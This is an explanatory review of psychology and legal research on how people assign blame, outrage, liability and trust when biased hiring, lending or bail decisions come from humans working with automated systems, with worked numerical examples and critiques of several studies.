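# Blame and trust when biased decisions come from people and automated systems working together

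## How people and software share decisions, and what it means to blame or trust them

Employers, banks, courts and public agencies use software to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whom to release before trial and whom to pay a benefit. The software produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A person then either considers that output when making the decision, or monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Sometimes the output is biased, meaning that it systematically disadvantages a group, such as women or an ethnic minority, without good reason. When people discover the bias, they must decide whom to blame and whom to keep trusting, with more candidates than if a person or a machine had acted alone.

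*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined bank. An internal audit finds that a lending team, made up of an AI model and a human employee, has been turning down qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow. The vendor argues that the model only "recommended" outcomes. The compliance unit cannot find one decisive act that caused the harm. The case is hard because all of this can be true at once.

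This result can occur without anyone at the bank wanting it. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), a group of US agencies traced discrimination by automated systems to fairly ordinary sources. The data may under-represent some people or reflect past prejudice. The model may be opaque even to the developer, the company that built the system. Or the developer may misjudge how the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, will use it.

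### Who can change the outcome

In hiring, for example, a recruiter who works alone reads every application and draws up the shortlist herself. She may be as biased as any software, but only she and a manager with the power to overrule her could have decided otherwise.

If the same recruiter uses a program that scores applicants, she becomes a person advised by software. Nothing happens until she acts, and she can override any result, meaning she can decide differently from what the system recommended. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. US courts consult it on bail and sentencing, but the judge still decides. The developer and deployer also have influence because they determine what the score measures and what the user sees, but they are not normally involved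 in individual cases.

In a supervised system, by contrast, the software's output generally stands unless a human supervisor steps in. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists the ways to do so in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for those institutions. A human supervisor can override, disregard or suspend an output. The checklist has a separate entry for "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the entire system over a suspected systemic fault without risking reprisal. The difference between correcting a case and halting the system matters greatly for bias, because bias is a pattern across many cases. A supervisor who sees one file at a time may never notice it, let alone be able to fix it.

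A fully automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. The people with power over the outcome are those who chose the data, the rules and the cut-off beforehand, or those who hear appeals afterwards. EU data protection law has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on that law, interprets "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention, so a decision can still count as solely automated even if a person is involved.

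Software meant to inform people's decisions can end up largely determining them. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives several examples. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

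Formally, the Durham officer was advised by software and the Polish adviser supervised a system. But if people like them accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the EDPS considers the process effectively automated. It also recommends that deployers presume a process is automated where operators rely heavily on recommendations. That seems right as a precaution, because an organisation chart shows only who is allowed to change an outcome. Finding out whether they can do so in practice takes evidence about workloads, information and managers' reactions.

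### Five judgements that share one word

The word "responsible" is too broad to be useful here, since a storm can be responsible for a flood, a mother for her child and a company for its debts. At least five judgements need to be separated.

To say that someone *caused* a harm is to say that it happened partly through what they did. This is a factual claim and, as Lima and colleagues point out, does not by itself carry a moral evaluation. *Blame* is a negative moral judgement of someone for the harm. *Moral outrage* is anger at a perceived wrong, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it on a scale. A person can be furious about a practice before knowing whom to blame for it. *Liability* is legal responsibility, which can exist without moral fault. Under vicarious liability, for instance, an employer may have to pay for what an employee did. *Trust* is willingness to rely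 on a person, system or organisation that could harm you. It concerns future decisions more than past ones, so someone who does not blame a friend for a crash may still refuse to lend them the car again.

Ordinary people only partly distinguish these senses of responsibility. Lima and colleagues ran two surveys of 200 people each, using bail cases adapted from real COMPAS data, and asked about eight senses of responsibility. The answers fell into two clusters: one of cause, blame, praise and liability, and another of present and future duties, such as having the task, the authority or the obligation to protect a defendant's rights. Respondents gave AI and human agents similar amounts of blame and liability for the same job, but assigned the duties far more to the humans. A survey limited to blame can therefore miss a difference in how people assign duties. The clustering also suggests that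 small gaps between ratings of cause, blame and liability may mean little, since respondents may not distinguish sharply between them.

### Intention, control and knowledge

In most psychological accounts, blame depends on what someone intended, what they could control and what they knew. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people judged whether an act was wrong mainly by what the agent believed and wanted. When assigning blame and punishment, they also considered whether the agent had caused harm. Suppose two recruiters both reject women out of prejudice, but a computer fault wipes one of the shortlists before anyone uses it. Cushman's findings suggest that people would think the two acts about equally wrong but put more blame on the recruiter whose shortlist was used.

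Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) proposed that observers assign blame in steps. Observers must identify an agent who caused the event before they can ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame is minimal if the agent's reasons justify it and maximal if they do not. If it was unintentional, observers ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. Cases of biased software mostly fall into the unintentional category. Few recruiters or vendors set out to exclude women, so the argument is about whether they had a duty to prevent the bias and the capacity to do so.

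Capacity depends partly on freedom. Nyilasy and colleagues note that an employee who narrowly follows orders is held less responsible than one who acts independently. In their example, Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the firm's executives bore more responsibility than its mechanics. Psychologists use the term perceived autonomy for how much freedom others think a person or machine has to choose its actions. The term applies awkwardly to someone supervising an automated system, who looks free because an override button exists but may not be free at all.

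An actor's knowledge has a subtler effect on how people judge causation. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which actors did exactly the same thing, without bad intent, and differed only in whether they knew something relevant to the outcome. Participants rated the knowledgeable actors as more of a cause because they could think of more ways those actors might have prevented the result. So judgements of causation, though supposedly factual, depend partly on some of the same things as blame. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe how people also reason backwards, from a bad outcome to the state of mind they think must have produced it.

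Blaming someone is a public act as well as a private thought. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities keep blame in check by expecting those who blame to point to evidence. When people and software share a decision, much of that evidence is in the deployer's logs and the vendor's test results, which the people harmed cannot easily access. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Madeleine Elish calls someone who is blamed despite having had little control a moral crumple zone.

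### An invented shortlist

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys screening software from a vendor and runs 200 applications through it, 100 from women and 100 from equally well-qualified men. The software recommends 20 women and 40 men. A recruiter who makes the final decision reviews the list and replaces two of the men with two women the software had not recommended.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio of selection rates |
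|---|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendation | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Recruiter's shortlist | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.58 |
| Shortlist after seven swaps | 27 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0.82 |

Both of the recruiter's changes helped women, but the ratio hardly moved. With equal treatment, about 30 of the 60 places would have gone to women. The software left them ten short, and her changes reduced the shortfall to eight.

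In the United States, the rejected women might have a claim of disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate impact is unlawful discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that an employer can be liable when a neutral employment practice disproportionately harms a protected class. The gap alone does not settle the case, because the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. According to HR-Guide's *EEO*, a claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that met its needs with less unequal results.

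For decades US agencies used a rule of thumb to judge whether a gap in selection rates was large enough to worry about. It appears in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s *Information on impact* (2010), a section of federal guidelines that date from 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. The recruiter's ratio of 0.58 is well under 0.80, and she would have needed seven swaps to reach 0.80.

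The four-fifths rule is only a screen. Smaller gaps can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if very few people are involved. Choosing one of five women and two of five men also gives a ratio of 0.50, but that is very weak evidence. In the invented case, chance would produce a gap as large as the final one only about 1 or 2 percent of the time.

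Under the "bottom line" provision of the same guidelines, if the total selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine the individual components. So a recruiter who made all seven swaps could have kept regulators from noticing the software, which would have gone on producing lists like the first one.

The rule has since lost its official standing, though the ratio is still a handy way to describe a gap. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to Epstein Becker Green, that opinion binds only the EEOC, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive it. In December the EEOC approved a final rule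 rescinding the guidelines, as SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

Now put the five questions to the software, the recruiter, the employer and the vendor.

The software, its vendor, the employer and the recruiter all played a causal part. The vendor built the software, whose scores put the men ahead. The employer chose to buy it and to draw the shortlist from its scores. The recruiter narrowed the gap, but she also approved 58 of the 60 recommendations, which turned them into a shortlist.

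Deciding whom to blame requires more facts than the numbers provide. If the recruiter saw applications one at a time and never saw the totals, she could hardly have known how lopsided the list was. If her screen showed 20 women against 40 men and she was free to reject the whole list, she knew about the imbalance and could have acted on it. Her two swaps could even count against her, since they may show that she had noticed something. Blame also depends partly on whether the employer checked the tool's results by sex before relying on it, whether the vendor had tested for this problem, and what the vendor told the employer. Many scholars think it makes no sense to blame the software, though Lima and colleagues found that people do so anyway.

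To measure outrage, a researcher would describe the case to observers and ask them to rate their anger at each party. Their ratings might well depend on whether the description mentioned the two swaps. An applicant who knows only that she was rejected may be angry at the employer because it is the only party she knows was involved.

Liability would fall first on the employer. Federal law forbids employers, unions and employment agencies to discriminate, and a disparate-impact claim does not require bad intent, so the recruiter's good intentions would not protect the company. Nobody can sue the software, because it is not a legal person. The vendor's liability is less clear, since a claimant would have to argue that the vendor acted as an employment agency or as the employer's agent. The employer might argue that the recruiter's choices broke the causal link between the software and the result,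 but that would be hard to show with 58 of 60 names unchanged.

Trust depends on who is trusting and what they have at stake. A rejected applicant has to decide whether applying to this employer again is worth her time. The recruiter has to decide how much weight to give the next set of scores. The recruiter's manager may think well of her for spotting two women the software had passed over, but still not rely on her to catch the next biased list. The employer may cancel the vendor's contract even if it blames the vendor for very little.

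## A hiring algorithm that discriminates on its own causes less outrage than a manager who does

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments comparing how people react to bias from software alone and to the same bias from a person alone. This comparison helps show what a human supervisor changes. More than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway took part, according to *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022), a news release about the research.

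The experiments drew on a real case at Amazon, which had built a machine-learning program to screen résumés. The program penalised résumés that contained phrases like "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped it and said it had never used it. Bigman and colleagues turned this into a story about an invented firm, AeonTech, which gets many applications from women for software engineering jobs but hires almost none of them. An external audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets between one and five stars and only the top-rated ones go on to a committee of executives. Some participants read that a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 had systematically given women fewer stars, and others read that a human resources (HR) specialist had done so.

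Even in this story, the algorithm does not hire anyone by itself, since the executives make the final choice. But they see only the applications that pass the first stage, which is where the bias occurs, according to the audit.

Bigman and colleagues predicted that people would be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, a difference they call the algorithmic outrage deficit. The opposite was also plausible, because one algorithm can turn away thousands of applicants where a single recruiter might turn away hundreds, and people tend to judge unusual behaviour more harshly than common behaviour.

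### From motive to outrage

They reason that hiring decisions are ambiguous. When a firm prefers a man to a woman, the cause could be prejudice or an honest view of the candidates' qualifications, so observers look for clues about the reason. A human recruiter might dislike women, but a program seems less likely to, because people doubt that it has feelings or desires. Observers who see less prejudice behind the decision then feel less outrage about it.

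In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about prejudice, such as that the HR specialist or the algorithm "is sexist" or "dislikes women". Agreement averaged 72 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm. Participants also rated the algorithm as much more objective (51 against 25). They still noticed the discrimination in both cases, and their ratings of how much women had suffered from it averaged 80 for the algorithm and 89 for the specialist.

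In the second experiment, 770 people also rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. Outrage averaged 73 when the specialist was at fault and 61 when the algorithm was. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the specialist would be more outraged about 62 percent of the time.

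Bigman and colleagues then tested whether perceived prejudice explained the difference. Participants rated the algorithm about 15 points less prejudiced than the specialist, and each additional point of perceived prejudice was associated with 0.85 more points of outrage. Multiplying the two gives 13 points, about the size of the whole gap in outrage. Once the analysis controlled for perceived prejudice, outrage at the specialist and the algorithm no longer differed significantly. Outrage was also related to whether participants thought the specialist or algorithm intended not to hire women, but perceived prejudice still predicted outrage after accounting for perceived intention.

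This kind of analysis cannot prove whether the perception of prejudice or the outrage came first. The same people rated both within a few minutes, and someone who is already angry may infer a bad motive because of that anger.

The basic effect is better supported. It was not statistically significant in the first 240 people, and the researchers then enlarged the sample, but it appeared in five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and is probably the best guide to how the general public would react.

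### Anger at the company

A company that uses a biased algorithm might hope to benefit from this reduced outrage. In the third experiment, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning about the discrimination.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR specialist screens applicants | 11 | 60 | 49 |
| Algorithm screens applicants | 24 | 65 | 41 |

Bigman and colleagues stress the smaller increase for the algorithm, which fits their theory. But participants already disliked the idea of an algorithm screening people, and by the end they were at least as angry at AeonTech when it used one as when a person did the screening. (The final difference of about four points was not statistically significant.) Asking about the algorithm beforehand may have kept that dislike in participants' minds.

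Using an algorithm did help the company slightly in the fourth experiment, in which each participant compared a company that used an algorithm with one that used an HR specialist. When both companies discriminated, participants judged the one with the algorithm less negatively, at 54 against 60 on a scale that combined blame, punishment and anger. When both were in the top 5 percent of technology companies for gender equality, the one with the algorithm got less praise and reward, at 42 against 51. A theory based on motive predicts both results, because people give a program little credit or condemnation for what it supposedly wants. For a company that expects its software to reduce inequality, the lost praise could matter more than the protection from blame.

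In the eighth experiment, participants, all men, read that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 if the specialist had rated the women and 49 if the algorithm had. The drop is large, but participants had just read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, and a program's ratings are arguably weaker proof of that than a person's. The experiment did not ask about disparate impact, which is central to Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit covered later.

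The outrage deficit does not seem to come from ignorance about AI. Bigman and colleagues put a similar story to employees of five Norwegian technology companies, asking them to imagine that their own employer had given a program, or a "Mr. Davie" from HR, complete power over hiring engineers. The 155 who passed the attention check were outraged either way, averaging 6.6 out of 7 for Mr. Davie and 6.2 for the program. The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI, and there was no gap among those whose self-reported knowledge was below average.

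The Norwegian workers were also about as likely in both cases to want the company to apologise, audit its hiring and recruit more women. This suggests that people can be less angry about a wrong but still want it put right just as much, though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference.

### The people behind the program

None of these stories described the people who wrote the algorithm. In the sixth experiment, some participants read that it came from Beyond Computers, a company founded and run by men. Men made up 95 percent of its programmers and were paid more than women, and the company had a reputation as a hostile place for women to work. Other participants read that the company was founded and run by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of men and women. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

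| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When its programmers were known to be sexist, the algorithm caused as much outrage as the HR specialist. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly have been a halo effect. Participants who disapproved of how Beyond Computers treated women may have expressed this when asked about its algorithm. But the result shows that software offers little protection from outrage once observers know of a person whose prejudice could explain the software's decision.

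A human-machine team always includes a person who could be prejudiced. If a recruiter with a history of sexist remarks approved a biased shortlist, the software's involvement probably wouldn't make people much less angry.

 

A reputation for fairness could reduce outrage, since the egalitarian company's algorithm caused less outrage than one whose makers were not described. Most supervisors have neither reputation. They typically go wrong by failing to notice a pattern, which looks more like carelessness than prejudice, and a theory of motive does not predict how harshly people judge carelessness. The lending-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, covered in the next section, are closer to that situation.

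In the seventh experiment, Bigman and colleagues tried to change the perceived motive without mentioning any people. They described the algorithm to one group as "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, and to the other as a tool for calculation. Participants saw more prejudice in the humanlike version (60 against 46 out of 100), but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that the added prejudice did increase outrage, but that this was cancelled out because people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more. That may be right, but they had predicted a difference in outrage. The evidence that prejudice drives outrage is therefore stronger when the prejudice could belong to an actual person.

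Observers can also condemn a company for the algorithm it chooses. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about a company choosing between an accurate but gender-biased algorithm and a fairer but less accurate one, for hiring or dismissing staff. Participants' moral emotions about the choice helped explain whether they would speak well or badly of the company. Their approval of the fairer algorithm also depended on how much less accurate it was.

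### Who gets the blame

Outrage at an event does not show whom people blame for it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked separately about the AI, its developer and its user (the deployer). In the first of three studies, 209 people read about Taylor, whom a technology firm's AI had rejected for a job. The AI either gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience or said it had rejected her because she was a woman.

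The sexist explanation substantially raised blame of the developer and, to a lesser extent, the firm, but did not reliably change blame of the AI. Two further studies described a hospital emergency room where an AI wrongly classified a patient as non-critical. In all three studies, a discriminatory explanation had the largest effect on blame of the developer and almost none on blame of the AI. If the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it can control, so they blame developers for how a system reaches its decisions and users for where they use it.

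This fits the theory of perceived prejudice fairly well. An openly sexist explanation is a reason to suspect somebody of sexism, and participants suspected people. However, none of the stories had a human making the same decision alone, so the studies cannot show whether using an AI reduces the total blame.

Participants still gave the AI some blame. When they explained their ratings, some wrote that the AI had made the decision or was at fault, and these participants blamed it about as much as they blamed the developer and user. Others rejected the idea of blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame. These written reasons explained far more of the variation in blame of the AI than the details of the story did. People who blamed the AI did not blame the developer any less and, if anything, blamed the developer slightly more.

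Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined whether people blame an AI more when they think it has something like a mind. Perceived mind has two parts: the apparent ability to plan and make decisions, and the apparent ability to have feelings. In the first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real events, including one in which an AI discriminated against disabled people, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

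Joo then made the AI seem more human. In one experiment it had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. Participants blamed this version more than a plain one (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but did not blame the company less. In another experiment, participants again had to divide 100 percent. The AI's share rose from 6 percent for the plain version to 10 percent for the humanlike one, while the company's fell from 29 to 23. Both differences were only just significant on a test that looked for a change in one direction.

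How the studies measured blame probably explains much of this disagreement. If the shares must add up to 100, giving more to the AI means giving less to another party. When people could rate each party freely, in Joo's second study and in all three by Lima and colleagues, they showed no sign of excusing the humans. In studies of supervisors too, a fixed total can make blame look as though it has moved from one party to another when people would have blamed both.

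### Newer evidence and people with more at stake

Apart from the 2026 work on accuracy and fairness, all these studies of outrage and blame predate 2025. Bigman and colleagues had published their studies, and Joo had collected data, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People who now use AI every day may have different ideas about what it can want or intend.

*Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* summarises earlier psychology research, describing greater tolerance of immoral decisions by AI as a common finding. But in a newer experiment, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. The researchers had registered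 their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

The Dutch finding concerns the organisation's responsibility, so it is compatible with lower outrage at the discriminatory act. But it casts doubt on whether the modest protection AeonTech had in some experiments extends to public agencies. Participants also held the agency more responsible when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when an outside supplier had. This could reward agencies for outsourcing, even though buying a system doesn't make it less biased.

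Most of this research also asks observers about harm to somebody else. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but among women the difference was smaller and not quite significant. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied members of the affected groups. In one experiment based on the Amazon case, 191 women rated a company whose hiring algorithm was biased either against women or in their favour. Their attitude to the company averaged 2.5 out of 7 when the algorithm disadvantaged women and 3.6 when it favoured them, partly because they thought the algorithm that disadvantaged women relied on stereotypes, such as women being emotional. Both versions involved an algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sexist recruiter would have angered them more.

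Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also found that the technical cause of the bias can matter to the people it affects. They told 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes in giving new doctors access to its buildings. When the system disadvantaged Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospital if the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.2 out of 7) than if it was not (4.0). The people affected may see unrepresentative data as a sign that nobody bothered to include them, even if the company offers it as an excuse.

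## An employee and an AI that share a lending decision

At AeonTech, either an algorithm or a specialist rated the women, so observers did not have to divide blame between the two. Nyilasy and colleagues examined how people divide it in four studies, published in April 2026, with 1,801 participants in total. They described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake and asked how responsible each member was. One member was always a person, and the other was an AI system in half the stories and a human colleague in the rest.

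The researchers predicted that people would assign more responsibility to the person when the partner was an AI, an effect they call AI-Induced Human Responsibility. It was at least as plausible that people would assign the person less. People often lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which should make them quick to blame the AI. They also tend to credit themselves with successes and blame others for failures (the self-serving bias), so anyone who imagines being on the team has a motive to blame the partner.

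### The same mistake with two kinds of partner

In Study 1, 302 members of an online research panel imagined working in a bank's loan department. They and their partner checked each application against identity documents and payslips and decided whether to accept or change the amount. They later learned that borrowing limits had depended on customers' backgrounds rather than their ability to repay, which had led to complaints about discrimination. An internal audit held the team responsible, but the story did not indicate which member was at fault.

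Participants then moved a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their partner. On the final scale, 0 means the partner bears all the responsibility and 100 means the participant does. The average was 47.81 with an AI and 40.81 with a colleague, a small difference (*d* = 0.24). Even participants with an AI partner took slightly less than half of the responsibility on average.

In Study 2, 602 people judged somebody else, "Employee 1", who worked with either an AI or "Employee 2". In one version, the team had falsified customers' financial information, and the bank had lent people more than they could repay. In the other, the team had put the wrong file numbers on some applications, which another team then had to correct. Participants used the slider to rate whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Nyilasy and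 colleagues averaged the three answers, here and in the two later studies. Combining causation with blame and punishment may not matter much, since Lima and colleagues found that people rate cause, blame and liability similarly.

Study 3 again used a first-person story, in which 296 participants imagined that their team had misjudged a customer's finances and approved loans the customer could not afford. Study 4 repeated the discrimination story with 601 new people. Half imagined being on the team, and the other half read about an employee called Jo.

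| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | With an AI | With a colleague | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory loan limits | Participant's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified information | Employee 1's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee 1's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3: unaffordable loans | Participant's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4: discriminatory loan limits | Jo's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
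| 4: discriminatory loan limits | Participant's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

The article's summary table gives an average of 65.59 for the employee who worked with an AI on the falsified files, but its main text gives 64.59. The lower figure is almost certainly right. With it, the gap between an AI and a colleague is 13.17 points for the falsified files. The average of that gap and the 11.13-point gap for the wrong file numbers is 12.15, which is exactly the overall effect that Nyilasy and colleagues report for Study 2. The higher figure would give 12.65.

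The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference in Study 2. People shifted responsibility towards the human about as much for a clerical error as for falsified finances. But the three smallest effects in the table all come from the discrimination stories. People may find an AI a more believable culprit for discrimination than for other mistakes, though this is a guess because none of the studies compared the two directly.

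Study 1 would be weak evidence by itself. Nyilasy and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.35 and found a smaller one. They did not register their plans in advance, though they published their data and code. In one supplementary analysis that accounted for the slider's direction, the result fell just short of statistical significance. But the effect appeared again in every later study, including the one that reused the discrimination story, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

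Study 4 doesn't quite support Nyilasy and colleagues' further conclusion that the effect is strong enough to override the self-serving bias. Participants still favoured themselves, taking eight to ten points less responsibility than they assigned Jo, whether the partner was an AI or a colleague. Having an AI partner increased responsibility by about as much as this bias reduced it, so people who imagined working with an AI took almost exactly as much responsibility (55.64) as others gave Jo when Jo worked with a colleague (55.08).

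Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When they judged two human employees in Study 2, most answered fairly close to the midpoint, probably because they had no reason to pick either one. In the falsification story, ratings were about twice as spread out when one of the two was an AI (a standard deviation of 23 points against 11). In Study 1, the standard deviation with an AI partner was 33. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would give about 29, so many people must have put most of the responsibility on themselves and many others must have put most of it on the AI. Lima and colleagues found a similar split between people who were willing to blame software and people who rejected the idea.

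### Who seems free to decide

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, such as its training data, instructions and guardrails. The person working with it then looks like the one who could have questioned a result or refused to go along with it, a contrast that doesn't arise when both partners are human.

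After rating responsibility in Study 2, participants used six more sliders to rate which team member had more freedom, for example to plan the work or make decisions without consulting anyone. A score of 50 meant equal freedom. Although the story gave both members the same job, Employee 1 scored about 71 when the partner was an AI and 53 when the partner was Employee 2.

The researchers then estimated how much of the effect perceived autonomy explained, much as Bigman and colleagues had done for prejudice. Having an AI partner raised the employee's perceived autonomy by 17.62 points, and each additional point of autonomy was associated with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. The indirect effect through autonomy was therefore 5.33 points, or about 44 percent of the total effect of 12.15, which leaves 6.82 points unexplained. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval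 of 3.06 to 7.88 points, or about a quarter to two-thirds of the total.

Even 44 percent may be too high, because participants rated autonomy after responsibility, on the same kind of slider with the same two names at the ends. Someone who had just moved three sliders towards the human may have moved the next six the same way to be consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not vary how much freedom the employee or the AI had, so cause and effect are as hard to tell apart here as they were for prejudice and outrage.

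Rival explanations had less support. People might have less confidence in a team that includes an AI, but in Study 1 they rated both kinds of team about equally capable. They might also feel that an AI threatens their worth as employees, and claim responsibility for a mistake to show that their own contribution still counts. Study 3 tested this by asking participants whether working with the partner made them feel devalued or question their abilities. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened by an AI partner than by a human one. Those who felt more threatened took slightly less responsibility, about two points less for each additional point of threat on a seven-point scale. If this explanation were right, they would have taken more.

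The third possibility is perceived mind, which Joo had linked to the share of blame people give an AI. In Study 4, participants rated how far the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI averaged 3.6 out of 7. A human colleague averaged 5.0 when participants read about Jo and 4.6 when they imagined being on the team. But these ratings did not predict how people divided responsibility, so they cannot account for the AI's smaller share.

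This is decent evidence against perceived mind as the main cause, but the studies did not compare it fairly with autonomy. No study measured both in the same people. Participants also compared the two members' autonomy on a slider, as they had done with responsibility, but rated mind only for the partner, on an ordinary seven-point scale. Answers given in the same format tend to correlate more strongly, which could have favored autonomy.

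*It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that freedom matters, because the researchers varied it. People did simulated jobs with an automated decision system that left them either more or less autonomy. In the first simulation, with 276 participants, those with less autonomy more often behaved unethically in ways that hurt customers and benefited the organisation. In the second, with 256, those with less autonomy felt less responsible for the bad consequences of their decisions and shifted responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

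So working with a machine does not make people feel more responsible if it leaves them little to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly suggest that their effect might reverse if rules left the employee little discretion or if the AI had broad authority of its own. But an employee's own sense of freedom may be very different from what observers assume. The observers in Study 2 judged Employee 1 much freer than the AI, although the story described no difference in their powers. If a bank privately punished staff for disagreeing with its AI, an employee there might feel barely responsible for a biased decision while rejected applicants assumed she had chosen freely.

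These findings apply only indirectly to supervised systems, because the bank's employee and AI were partners with the same task and the story never mentioned an override. A supervisor with a formal power to override the AI would presumably look even freer, and her share of the responsibility might be larger than the roughly 64 points that observers gave Employee 1 and Jo. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing this next, and also whether it matters if the organisation calls the AI an adviser or a joint decision-maker.

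### A share and an amount

The slider in the bank studies has the same drawback as Joo's fixed total of 100 percent. It measures the employee's share of the responsibility but not how much responsibility people assign to her. A score of 64 for the employee could mean that people blame her heavily, or that they blame her only slightly and the AI even less.

The article describes Study 1's responsibility measure inconsistently. The main text describes a slider from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which would measure an amount of responsibility. The appendix, which reproduces the survey, has a slider between "You" and the partner, under a question about which party was more responsible. The appendix is more likely to be right, in which case all four studies measured shares of responsibility.

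None of the studies included an employee or an AI working alone, so they cannot show whether adding an AI raises or lowers the blame on someone who used to decide without help.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes scenarios in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare where the result suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in such decisions. They held the person about as responsible as when another human had given advice.

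An AI partner seems to increase human responsibility in the bank and reduce it in the MIT scenarios, but the comparisons differ. The MIT researchers tested the effect of giving a decision-maker help from an AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a colleague with an AI.

The table uses invented numbers for a loan officer and her partner to show how both results can hold. Observers rate each of them separately from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the officer's share of the total.

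| Invented case | Officer | Partner | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides alone | 80 | – | 100% |
| With a colleague | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| With an AI that relieves her less than a colleague | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| With an AI that relieves her as much as a colleague | 60 | 34 | 64% |

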